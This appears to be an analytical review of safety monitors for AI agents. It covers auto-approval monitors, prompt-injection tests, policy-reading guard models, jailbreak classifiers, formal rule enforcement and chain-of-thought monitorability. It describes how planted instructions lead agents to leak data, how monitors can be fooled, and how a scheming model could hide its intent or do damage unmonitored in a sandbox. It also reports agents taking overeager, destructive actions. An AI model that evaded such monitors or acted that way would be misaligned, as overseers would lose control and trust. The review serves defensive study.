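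*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compared three coding agents and found that the monitors in Alibaba's Qwen Code and Anthropic's Claude Code read user messages and tool calls but not tool results, while the Codex monitor gets a shortened version of the results. In the "cancel my job" case, the Codex monitor could check that the job number came from a real lookup, but it would also read any text an attacker had planted in the job list. We can't tell which choice is better from the products' overall scores, because the products also use different models and check different actions.

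Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A user approving these actions by hand would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three.

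Auto-review approved 99.1% of a larger sample of requests that users had approved. Including actions that never needed a review, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. The 0.9% of requests it refused is only a rough measure of false alarms, because users approve almost everything and some of the refusals may have been correct. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because OpenAI counts only requests to leave the sandbox, which are presumably riskier than the average tool call.

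The safety tests used existing and synthetic cases, because really dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic:

| Threat | Recall | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | Unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations |
| Prompt injection | 99.3% | Running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading data |
| Hard version of MonitoringBench, a test set for monitors | 96.1% | Trajectories in which the monitor would reject at least one action |

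The prompt injection figure is too favorable because it excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. A footnote gives the recall as 90.2% with those cases included. OpenAI says the monitor mostly let them through because they were not serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. If so, some test cases are mislabeled, but only the lower figure covers the whole test. The MonitoringBench score is also too favorable, since a trajectory with several bad actions gives the monitor several chances to catch one.

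OpenAI's monitor had 90.3% recall on overeager actions, compared with 83% for Anthropic's monitor. These figures don't show which monitor is better, because Anthropic tested on real incidents and had only 52 of them.

Both developers acknowledge that their monitors can fail. Trębacz and colleagues found during testing that Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that its monitor may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or context is missing. OpenAI also says that Auto-review is not a defence against scheming. A model that hides its intent could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions are not monitored. OpenAI recommends monitoring the chain of thought as well.

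### Whether the monitor does better than a person

Most users of these products would otherwise approve actions themselves, so a monitor can be worth having even if it misses a fair amount. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved. If the testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, they would have caught only six of the 116 it missed.

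The setting was artificial, partly because the code belonged to someone else. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not what the study was measuring, and this may have made them more careful. But nothing dangerous could run, because only the text of the prompt had changed, and having nothing at stake probably made them less careful.

The choice of commands matters more. They were clearly dangerous, and auto mode has a long list of dangerous commands to check against. When the danger depends on what the user meant, a real user has an advantage over both the monitor and a paid tester, because only the user knows what they meant. A developer who cares about a branch may well notice its name in a delete command, even after approving fifty other prompts. The study shows that a monitor beats an inattentive person at spotting obvious dangers, but it gives much less reason to prefer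 the monitor for the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues tested.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

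This avoids the artificial setting, but the users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work to begin with. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common harm is in either mode overall. The difference is in the same direction as in the tester study, but I would put less weight on it.

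### Tests against prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code with Codex in July 2026. The company used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, in which planted instructions tried to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak data or commit fraud. It ran each scenario ten times. Anthropic reports these results:

| Agent | Share of attacks that succeeded without the monitor | Share that succeeded with the monitor |
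|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

No attacks succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, which is about two in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720 attacks. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test shows that these models resist injections well but shows very little about the monitor. Codex provides better evidence that a monitor helps, since Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

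The comparison between the companies also has limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the protections built into each company's browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

A test that Anthropic ran for the release of Claude Opus 5 is more informative because it included models that were easier to fool. It covered 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts each, and compared models without safeguards to the same models in auto mode. When the models reasoned before acting, auto mode reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08% (one success in 1,290 attempts) and on Claude Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero.

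However, auto mode also includes probes that scan tool results for planted instructions and warn the agent about them, and the browser test switched on the probes and the monitor together. In a separate coding test, the probes alone reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.0% to 2.1%. If they were about as effective in the browser, the monitor must have stopped most of the attacks that got past them, but the two tests used different attacks and environments. A run with the monitor on and the probes off would measure the monitor's effect directly.

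## The case for judging content against a written policy

When a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the answer is what the user authorised. The chatbot takes no action, so a monitor that compares tool calls with the user's request has nothing to check. The harm is in the text, and a monitor can catch it only by comparing the text with rules about what the model may write.

Those rules vary between services. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to screen out reviews that look fake. A general list of harmful content would probably include neither. Rules also change. OpenAI often launches a model with strict rules, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A monitor that reads the policy each time it judges something can apply a new rule as soon as someone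 writes it, without retraining.

The same argument applies to agents. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaGuard* that sending a document may be fine in one application and forbidden in another. The exact wording of a rule matters too. An agent that tries to delete a record and gets an error has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them.

### From fixed categories to rules in the prompt

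To build older moderation classifiers, developers label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe according to a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is not given the policy itself. It is fast and takes little compute to run, but the developers have to train it again when the policy changes.

Meta's Llama Guard was an early step away from this approach. To build it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started from a small version of the Llama 2 language model and had Meta's in-house testers label 13,997 prompts and the responses to them. The labels covered six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. Llama Guard classifies text as "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category of harm if it is unsafe.

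It judges the user's prompt and the chatbot's response as separate tasks. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response counts as criminal planning.

The list of categories was part of Llama Guard's prompt, so a developer could swap in a different one. To teach the model to use the list, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the category that a training example violated and changed the label to "safe". But the model learned from only six categories, and some had very few examples, such as suicide and self-harm, with only 89 prompts.

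More recent guards with fixed categories still do badly on rules outside those categories. Feng and colleagues tested two versions of one such guard, Qwen3Guard, on DynaBench, a benchmark with user-defined rules. Each caught only about 2% of the violations. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to read such rules, caught 69%. Qwen3Guard may have been working as designed, since breaking a shop's refund rule, for instance, is not harmful in the usual sense.

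Putting new rules in the prompt does not guarantee that a guard will follow them. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, explains that guards often learn to assign a fixed label based on how the content looks. To try to prevent this, Ant Group trained its guard on the same content under different rules. An added exemption could make an unsafe example safe, and a broadened rule could make a safe one unsafe. The resulting guard was right 74% of the time on a test in which the rules changed, compared with 65% for a general model of similar design.

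*LPG* (2026) tested whether a guard follows the policy. It took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and asked for a new verdict, which should have been "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, despite its training on written rules. Its good score on DynaBench may therefore come in large part from recognising the kinds of content that usually break rules. Any operator can run the same test on their own policy with very little work.

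### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open version of its internal tool Safety Reasoner. Anyone can download and modify the model, which comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b. To teach Safety Reasoner to reason from the policy to the label, OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts.

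OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how a developer uses the model:

1. The developer puts the policy in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the operator's instructions.
2. The content to judge goes in the user message. It can be a user's post, a model's answer or a whole conversation.
3. The developer chooses low, medium or high reasoning effort. The default is medium.
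4. The model reasons about the policy in one channel and gives its verdict in another. The verdict can be a bare 0 or 1, or it can include the rule that the content broke and a short rationale.

Developers can change the rules just by editing the system message. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI released teen safety policies for the model, written as prompts, with input from organisations such as Common Sense Media. Developers can also include several policies at once, though each addition makes the model slightly less accurate.

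OpenAI tested that harder case on its own data. It gave the model several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the right label under every one. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results, along with F1 scores on two public test sets. F1 combines precision and recall into one number: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

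| Model | Correct under all policies | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46% score comes from a strict test, because an item counted as correct only if the model judged every policy correctly. If each item came with five policies (an invented number) and errors were independent, the model would have been right about 86% of the time on each policy.

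On this test, the specialised training added 12 to 14 points to the scores of the general gpt-oss models, and the trained 20b version did about as well as GPT-5 Thinking, a more capable general model. On the public test sets, it added only about three or four points. These sets mostly cover familiar kinds of harm, such as hate and harassment, which general models probably recognise without much help from a policy. The results suggest that the training matters most when the rules are complicated.

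### Where reasoning from the policy falls short

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Judging content against a written policy works better when a risk is new or examples are scarce. A company that has enforced the same rule for years and kept records of its moderators' decisions may be better off training a classifier.

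The computing power required is another limit. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find the relevant content and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

The reasoning can also be misleading. OpenAI did not train it to look right, for much the same reasons that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives against doing so. OpenAI warns that, as a result, the reasoning can include made-up content and may not reflect the policy the developer supplied. A developer who reads the reasoning to learn why the model blocked a post could find a rule that is not in the policy.

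A guard can reason well and still give the wrong verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that identify a request as harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, or find nothing wrong and then label it unsafe. Guards were worse at detecting harm on examples where the policy, reasoning and verdict were less consistent with one another. An operator could send inconsistent cases to a person, since a contradiction is often easier to spot than the harm itself.

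### Scores from 2026

In newer tests, gpt-oss-safeguard ranks near the top, though not at every setting. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared it with several other guards and one they had built at the bank Capital One, using five public safety benchmarks and a set of written policies that were not used to train their own guard. (This AdaGuard is unrelated to the one by Feng and colleagues.)

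| Model | Average F1 on all six tests | F1 on the unseen policies | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 0.8 seconds |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 83.9% | 79.4% | 6.7 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 90.5% | 86.7% | 8.1 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 90.0% | 86.6% | 22.1 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.0% | 77.7% | 63.0 seconds |
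| Gemma-4-26b | 90.3% | 88.8% | 3.9 seconds |
| Capital One's AdaGuard | 90.3% | 88.2% | 7.5 seconds |

High reasoning effort took nearly eight times as long as low effort and gave much worse results. The longer reasoning may have led the model to abandon correct initial judgments, or it may have caused a technical problem. Either way, more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a guard more accurate. AdaGuard is designed to avoid unnecessary reasoning by deciding for each rule whether to reason at all.

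Gemma-4-26b, a general model from Google with no extra training as a guard, matched AdaGuard's average in about half the time, which weakens the case for building specialised guards. AdaGuard's advantage is that it is smaller and needs much less memory. The unseen policies also favoured AdaGuard somewhat, because Kazemi Rad and colleagues generated them with the same process as its training data.

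Guards may not even need to reason. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier with no written reasoning matched a much larger reasoning guard. It suggests that either the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help or nobody has shown that moderation needs it.

The first explanation seems more likely for custom policies, because most benchmarks barely test them. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, for example, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-safeguard the same broad safety policy for all 7,232 prompts. This allows a fair comparison with guards that have fixed categories, but it doesn't test the ability to follow a new policy, which is the main reason to choose gpt-oss-safeguard. Artificial Analysis lists that ability among the things future benchmarks should test.

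NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* makes a similar distinction for its guard, which can run with or without reasoning. NVIDIA recommends the faster mode without reasoning for standard categories and says that reasoning improves performance on complex or unfamiliar policies.

### Reading an answer beside its question

"Double the amount and leave it overnight" could be advice about bread dough or about a poison, and a monitor that reads only the answer can't distinguish the two. Checking the question separately may not help either, because a question can look ordinary until the model's answer shows what it meant.

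Anthropic faced this problem with its Constitutional Classifiers, which stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They too start from a written policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It allows help with college chemistry homework, for example, but forbids help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content, then trains the classifiers on those examples, so the classifiers don't reason from the document itself when they judge a conversation. Changing a rule therefore means generating new examples and training again, but the finished classifiers can be very fast.

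The first version had one classifier for questions and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. It checks the question first, then checks the answer every few words as the model writes, so the system can stop the answer partway through if it turns harmful.

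This made the safeguard harder to beat but 50% more expensive to run, so the researchers added a cheap first check. In their second design, a small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. The final design instead uses an activation probe as the first check, which adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers Claude has already computed while writing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

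To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
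| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The jailbreak rates are based on very few cases. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak against the final design in about 198,000 attempts and two against the exchange classifier in 226,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together, the three designs that read both sides of the conversation had eight high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. That rate is less than half as high, which is reasonable evidence that reading the question and answer together helps, although the models and some of the test conditions also changed.

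The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The system ran in the background and would have refused one query in 2,000, which Anthropic presents as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The improvement looks smaller beside the other designs in the table, two of which refused less than the final one. The final design's main advantage is that it adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

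In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final design. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the paid testers had also failed to find one against the previous design, while experts outside that programme succeeded with a lot of effort and some automated tools.

### Code review as an output check

Code can also do harm after a model has written it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the automated reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. When a person or an agent proposes a change to a shared codebase, known as a *pull request*, the reviewer reads the change and comments on any serious problems. Whoever proposed the change then decides what to do. Teams can adjust what the reviewer reports by adding written guidelines to their project.

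Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. They wanted a comment to appear only if its expected benefit was greater than its expected cost:

value of a comment = chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, using invented figures, that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that would save two minutes is not worth making even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes five. False alarms also do harm that is harder to measure in minutes, because developers bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and it can't catch bugs in code it doesn't see.

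The same formula gives a much lower threshold for sabotage. If a hidden backdoor would create 10,000 minutes of work, a warning is worth making even if it has only a 0.15% chance of being right. A reviewer tuned to report only high-confidence problems would withhold many such warnings. High precision suits a tool for catching ordinary bugs, but a company worried about deliberate sabotage needs another check with a much lower threshold.

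Training a coding model also calls for different priorities than reviewing real code. In training, an automated check grades the model's attempts and no developer has to read the false alarms, so it makes sense to catch as many mistakes as possible. The check can use extra information about what the task requires, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the author intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat training checks and code review as separate jobs.

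More context made the reviews much better. Most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps some of the surrounding code. GPT-5 found many important bugs this way but also raised many false alarms. When it could search the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. Extra context had hurt Anthropic's auto mode monitor, but that context included the agent's own account of its work, whereas the code reviewer could look things up and test them itself.

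By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. For pull requests written entirely by Codex, the figure was 46%. These rates are only a rough guide to precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change just to resolve a comment.

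Recall is harder to judge. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test doesn't cover bugs that both reviewers would miss. Codex also uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the writer and reviewer could miss the same bugs. OpenAI checks for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds real problems in code from people and from Codex, and so far it has seen no sign that the reviewer is much less effective on Codex's work. But this comparison would not reveal bugs that Codex can neither avoid nor recognise, and a team that treats a clean review as a guarantee would have no reason to look for them.

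## The case for enforcing policy with program rules

A guard model that reads a written policy can still misapply it. Suppose an airline lets customers cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it. A program can compare the booking time with the cancellation time, and it will always give the same answer for the same times. A model will usually get this right, but not always. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 actions by customer-service agents against the rules of an airline and a shop. In 30 cases, its verdict contradicted facts in the record. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour window.

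The fourth camp would put such conditions into code that checks the tool, its arguments and the state of the system, such as the booking's record. An agent can't persuade a program to make an exception, the check takes microseconds, and developers can test its behavior in advance or even prove how it will behave. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that many requirements need only very simple rules, such as blocking every tool except login until the customer has logged in.

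### Rules over the order of events

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. "Look up the booking before cancelling it" is an example, which in simplified notation could be:

```
cancel_reservation(B)
  requires  ONCE get_reservation_details(B)
```

ONCE means that the event happened at some earlier point. It is one of three time operators in the LeanGuard system (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, *LEANGUARD*, 2026). The other two cover what happened immediately before and what has stayed true since some event. B stands for the same booking in both lines, so looking up a different booking doesn't satisfy the rule. The history comes from the software's own log, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by claiming to have looked up the booking.

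*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a coding agent, which can't publish code until a security scan has passed after every edit. In the paper's demonstration, the agent added a search feature that would have let an attacker run database commands. The ordinary tests passed, but the rule blocked publication. The agent then ran the scan and fixed the vulnerability it found.

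### Rules over where data came from

An email to an outside address may be harmless if it summarises a public document, but not if the agent has also read a secret file and a web page with planted instructions. Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result, and notes which earlier events could have influenced each one. A rule can then use that record:

```
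block  send(E)
  if   E goes to an outside recipient
  and  E depends on untrusted input
  and  E depends on secret data
```

Dependence carries over from one step to the next, so a summary of a summary of a secret file still counts as secret. The real rules are written in Datalog, a logic-based language for querying databases.

In a small test, an agent encountered a planted instruction to email secret merger plans to an outsider. When only a prompt forbade this, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With program rules in place, it never sent them, and it still completed a legitimate email task every time.

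The difficulty is that anything a language model writes could depend on everything it has read. After one untrusted page, a strict rule would block nearly every later action that matters. Palumbo and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, using a GPT-4o agent that received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
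|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Reminder, and no consequential action after reading untrusted content | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Reminder, and checks on where each argument came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The argument checks allow an email to an address the user typed, even if the agent has since read a malicious page. The checks recover much of the lost usefulness, but the agent's task completion rate is still 21 percentage points lower than with the reminder alone.

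### Compiling a written policy into rules

Most policies are in ordinary language, and translating them into code by hand is slow. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS to do most of this work. A language model reads the policy and proposes rules, using a fixed list of conditions that a person has already programmed. It does this five times. An ordinary program then repairs or discards proposals that could not work, and keeps those that most of the five runs agree on. After that, the rules run without a model. One of them, slightly simplified, is:

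```
forbid   update_reservation_flights
when     cabin_is_basic_economy
because  "Basic economy flights cannot be modified"
```

The middle step was essential. The model turned a sentence about identifying the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The blocked tools included the two that identify customers, so no conversation could have progressed. Such structural defects affected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the proposed shop rules. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate experiment, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not function.

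They tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The share of the agent's database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The starting figures assume that a customer's "yes" covers only one change. If it can cover several, the starting figures are 36.8% and 13.6%, and the improvement is still large.

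Yu and colleagues also built a model-based monitor that read the whole conversation before each change. Agents completed about 47% of airline tasks with either the rules or the monitor, but the monitor made the simulations 74% longer.

### How LeanGuard performed

LeanGuard, from November 2026, offers a stronger guarantee. Its rules are in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and Sankar and colleagues proved that the guard allows a call exactly when the formal rules permit it:

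allow = some permission applies, **and** every requirement holds, **and** no prohibition applies, **and** no necessary fact is missing or malformed

They tested it on 278 τ²-bench tasks from a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, with five Qwen models as agents. The guard stopped 1,702 calls over two rounds of testing, and they sorted the violations into five kinds. Some calls belong to more than one:

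| Kind of violation | Example | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid call | Using a tool that only the customer can use | 551 |
| Wrong state | Cancelling a flight that has already left | 157 |
| Wrong order | Cancelling a booking without looking it up | 411 |
| No authority | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation | 572 |
| Prohibited | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 |

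Without the guard, at least 33 forbidden calls went through and changed data, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With it, none did. That zero follows from the design, because the guard runs only the calls its rules allow. The effect on task success is more informative:

| | Shop | Airline | Telecoms | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 73.9% | 68.8% | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Guard that only refuses | 65.3% | 68.0% | 73.0% | 68.9% |
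| Guard that names the broken rule and gives a hint | 66.0% | 71.2% | 75.8% | 70.9% |

The overall drop of 1.8 points with hints could be chance, but the drop of 3.8 points without them probably isn't. The shop accounts for the loss in both cases. One possible reason is a rule limiting how often the agent can modify an order, which was stricter than the shop's written policy and caused 158 refusals.

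Hints helped because agents often repeated a refused call when they didn't know what was wrong with it. Lean can also search for a corrected call and prove that the rules allow it. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, and the search typically took two milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran this search only on recorded conversations, so they don't know how much it would help a working agent.

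LeanGuard could model every tool in τ²-bench, but not every tool in DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in several industries. Of the calls it blocked during DTap attacks, 13% were blocked because they used tools whose effects it could not determine, such as general shell commands. (This figure excludes the medical tasks, where a setup problem distorted the results.) Blocking unknown calls is safe, but a coding agent does much of its work through the shell. Program rules therefore suit a customer-service agent with a few dozen fixed tools much better than they suit Claude Code or Codex.

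On DTap, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had permission only to read data, and their success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecoms tasks are a fairer test because few of them require changing data. On these, the success rate for ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%, while the rate for direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The attacks that still worked caused harm through the agent's text, for example by misreporting a bill, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

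### What a program can decide

A program can decide a condition if the answer is in the tool call, a trusted database or the log. Many policy conditions meet this test, but some of the most important don't:

| Condition | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|
| The booking has at most five passengers | Yes, from the tool call |
| The order belongs to this customer | Yes, from the shop's database |
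| The agent looked up the booking first | Yes, from the log |
| The customer agreed to the change | Yes, if they press a button beside the exact change, but not reliably from free text |
| Insurance covers the reason for cancelling | Yes, if the customer picks the reason from a list, but not reliably from free text |
| The action is what the user meant | No |

A rule that requires customer confirmation looks mechanical but can depend on a judgement. LeanGuard requires a record that the customer approved the exact change. In the τ²-bench tests, a separate model produced that record by reading the conversation, and it sometimes made mistakes, such as leaving the customer's payment limit out of an approval. The proof covers what the guard does with the record, but not whether the customer agreed.

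NOMOS worked less well when the right action depended on what the user meant. On AgentDojo's Slack messaging tasks, its rules let the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user had named. The rules stopped every attack, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. A user might say "summarise the article Bob posted and send it to the team", which requires opening a link the user never named. The rule can't distinguish Bob's link from an attacker's. On banking tasks, where users more often name the recipient or have paid them before, success fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

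A program can check whether a branch is on the shared server and a year old, but not whether the user meant to include it when asking to "clean up old branches".

### Whether the rules match the policy

A program will enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. The basic economy rule above blocked cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows when customers keep the same flights, even though the rule looks like a faithful copy of the policy sentence it came from. Yu and colleagues had made the same mistake in the hand-written rules they used for scoring, so the scores couldn't reveal it.

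NOMOS also compiled a telecoms rule backwards. The policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had succeeded.

Replaying old conversations is an easy way to test rules, but it catches a faulty rule only if the conversations include a case the rule gets wrong. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy into rules five times, revising each version until it agreed with a model judge on every recorded decision. The five versions' success rates on three new tasks still ranged from 67% to 100%. The worst version failed one task in all five attempts because it blocked a legitimate cancellation. The recorded conversations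 contained no cancellation that the agent should have made, so a rule against all cancellations would have passed. An operator should therefore test every rule on actions it should allow as well as actions it should block.

Translating a policy into rules can also leave out clauses. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop test, 21 broke two clauses for which NOMOS had no rule. Lean's proofs can't catch any of these errors, because they start from the formal rules. Someone who knows the policy still has to check the rules against it, including those that users write themselves, such as the over-broad permissions common in Claude Code.

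### Combining rules with models

A rule can call a model for the one condition that requires judgement. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with a personal assistant that answers questions from its owner's manager. When the manager asked whether the owner, Alex, was free that week, the assistant drafted a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments and stress over a failed pitch. A rule sent the draft to a model to check whether it gave reasons for Alex being busy. The rule blocked the draft because it did, and the assistant's next version gave only the times. A cleverly worded reply could get past this check. The system requires a recorded approval from a vice president before data about an unreleased product can be shared with a client, and this rule doesn't use a model.

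A model can also review what the rules let through. In the LeanGuard test with hints, a model judge flagged 97 calls that the guard had allowed. Of these, 34 concerned behaviour that no rule covered, such as handing a customer to a human too early, though the written policy doesn't regulate some of that behaviour either. Most of the others were disputes over whether the customer had consented, or over facts the judge couldn't see. In several cases, it objected to switching on roaming for customers whose records showed they were abroad. Such a review can help find missing rules, but someone has to check the judge's objections against the records.

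For coding agents, rules can settle the clear cases and leave the rest to a model, as in auto mode. The model shouldn't be able to overrule a hard prohibition, because an attacker who fooled the model would then get past the rule too. In the branch case, a rule could pause every deletion on the shared server, and a model could then decide whether the request clearly covers the deletion or the agent should ask first.

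## Whether written reasoning still shows what a model intends

Program rules work the same way regardless of the agent's reasoning, but a monitor that reads the reasoning depends on the text to show why the agent acted. Suppose the agent that deleted the shared branches had written "the user probably meant the local ones, but I'll delete them all". The monitor could have identified the problem from that sentence. If the agent had written nothing, the monitor would have had no reasoning to check, and if it had made up a plausible argument for a decision it had made for other reasons, the monitor would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

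Reading the reasoning also means that the monitor has more text to process and that developers have to avoid training methods that would make the reasoning shorter or more presentable. These drawbacks are worth accepting only while the reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions. In December 2025, OpenAI found that reading the reasoning helped monitors a great deal. Nine months later, its newest model did considerably worse on the same kind of test.

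### How OpenAI measures monitorability

UK AISI uses *monitorability* broadly, to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from all the available evidence. OpenAI's narrower measure, used in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is whether a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from a particular source, usually the chain of thought. The prediction can fail because the text leaves out relevant information (a failure of *faithfulness*) or because the monitor can't understand the text (a failure of *legibility*).

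A monitor can follow written reasoning that leaves out some steps. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the working. Guan and colleagues therefore care about faithfulness only where a gap would mislead the monitor.

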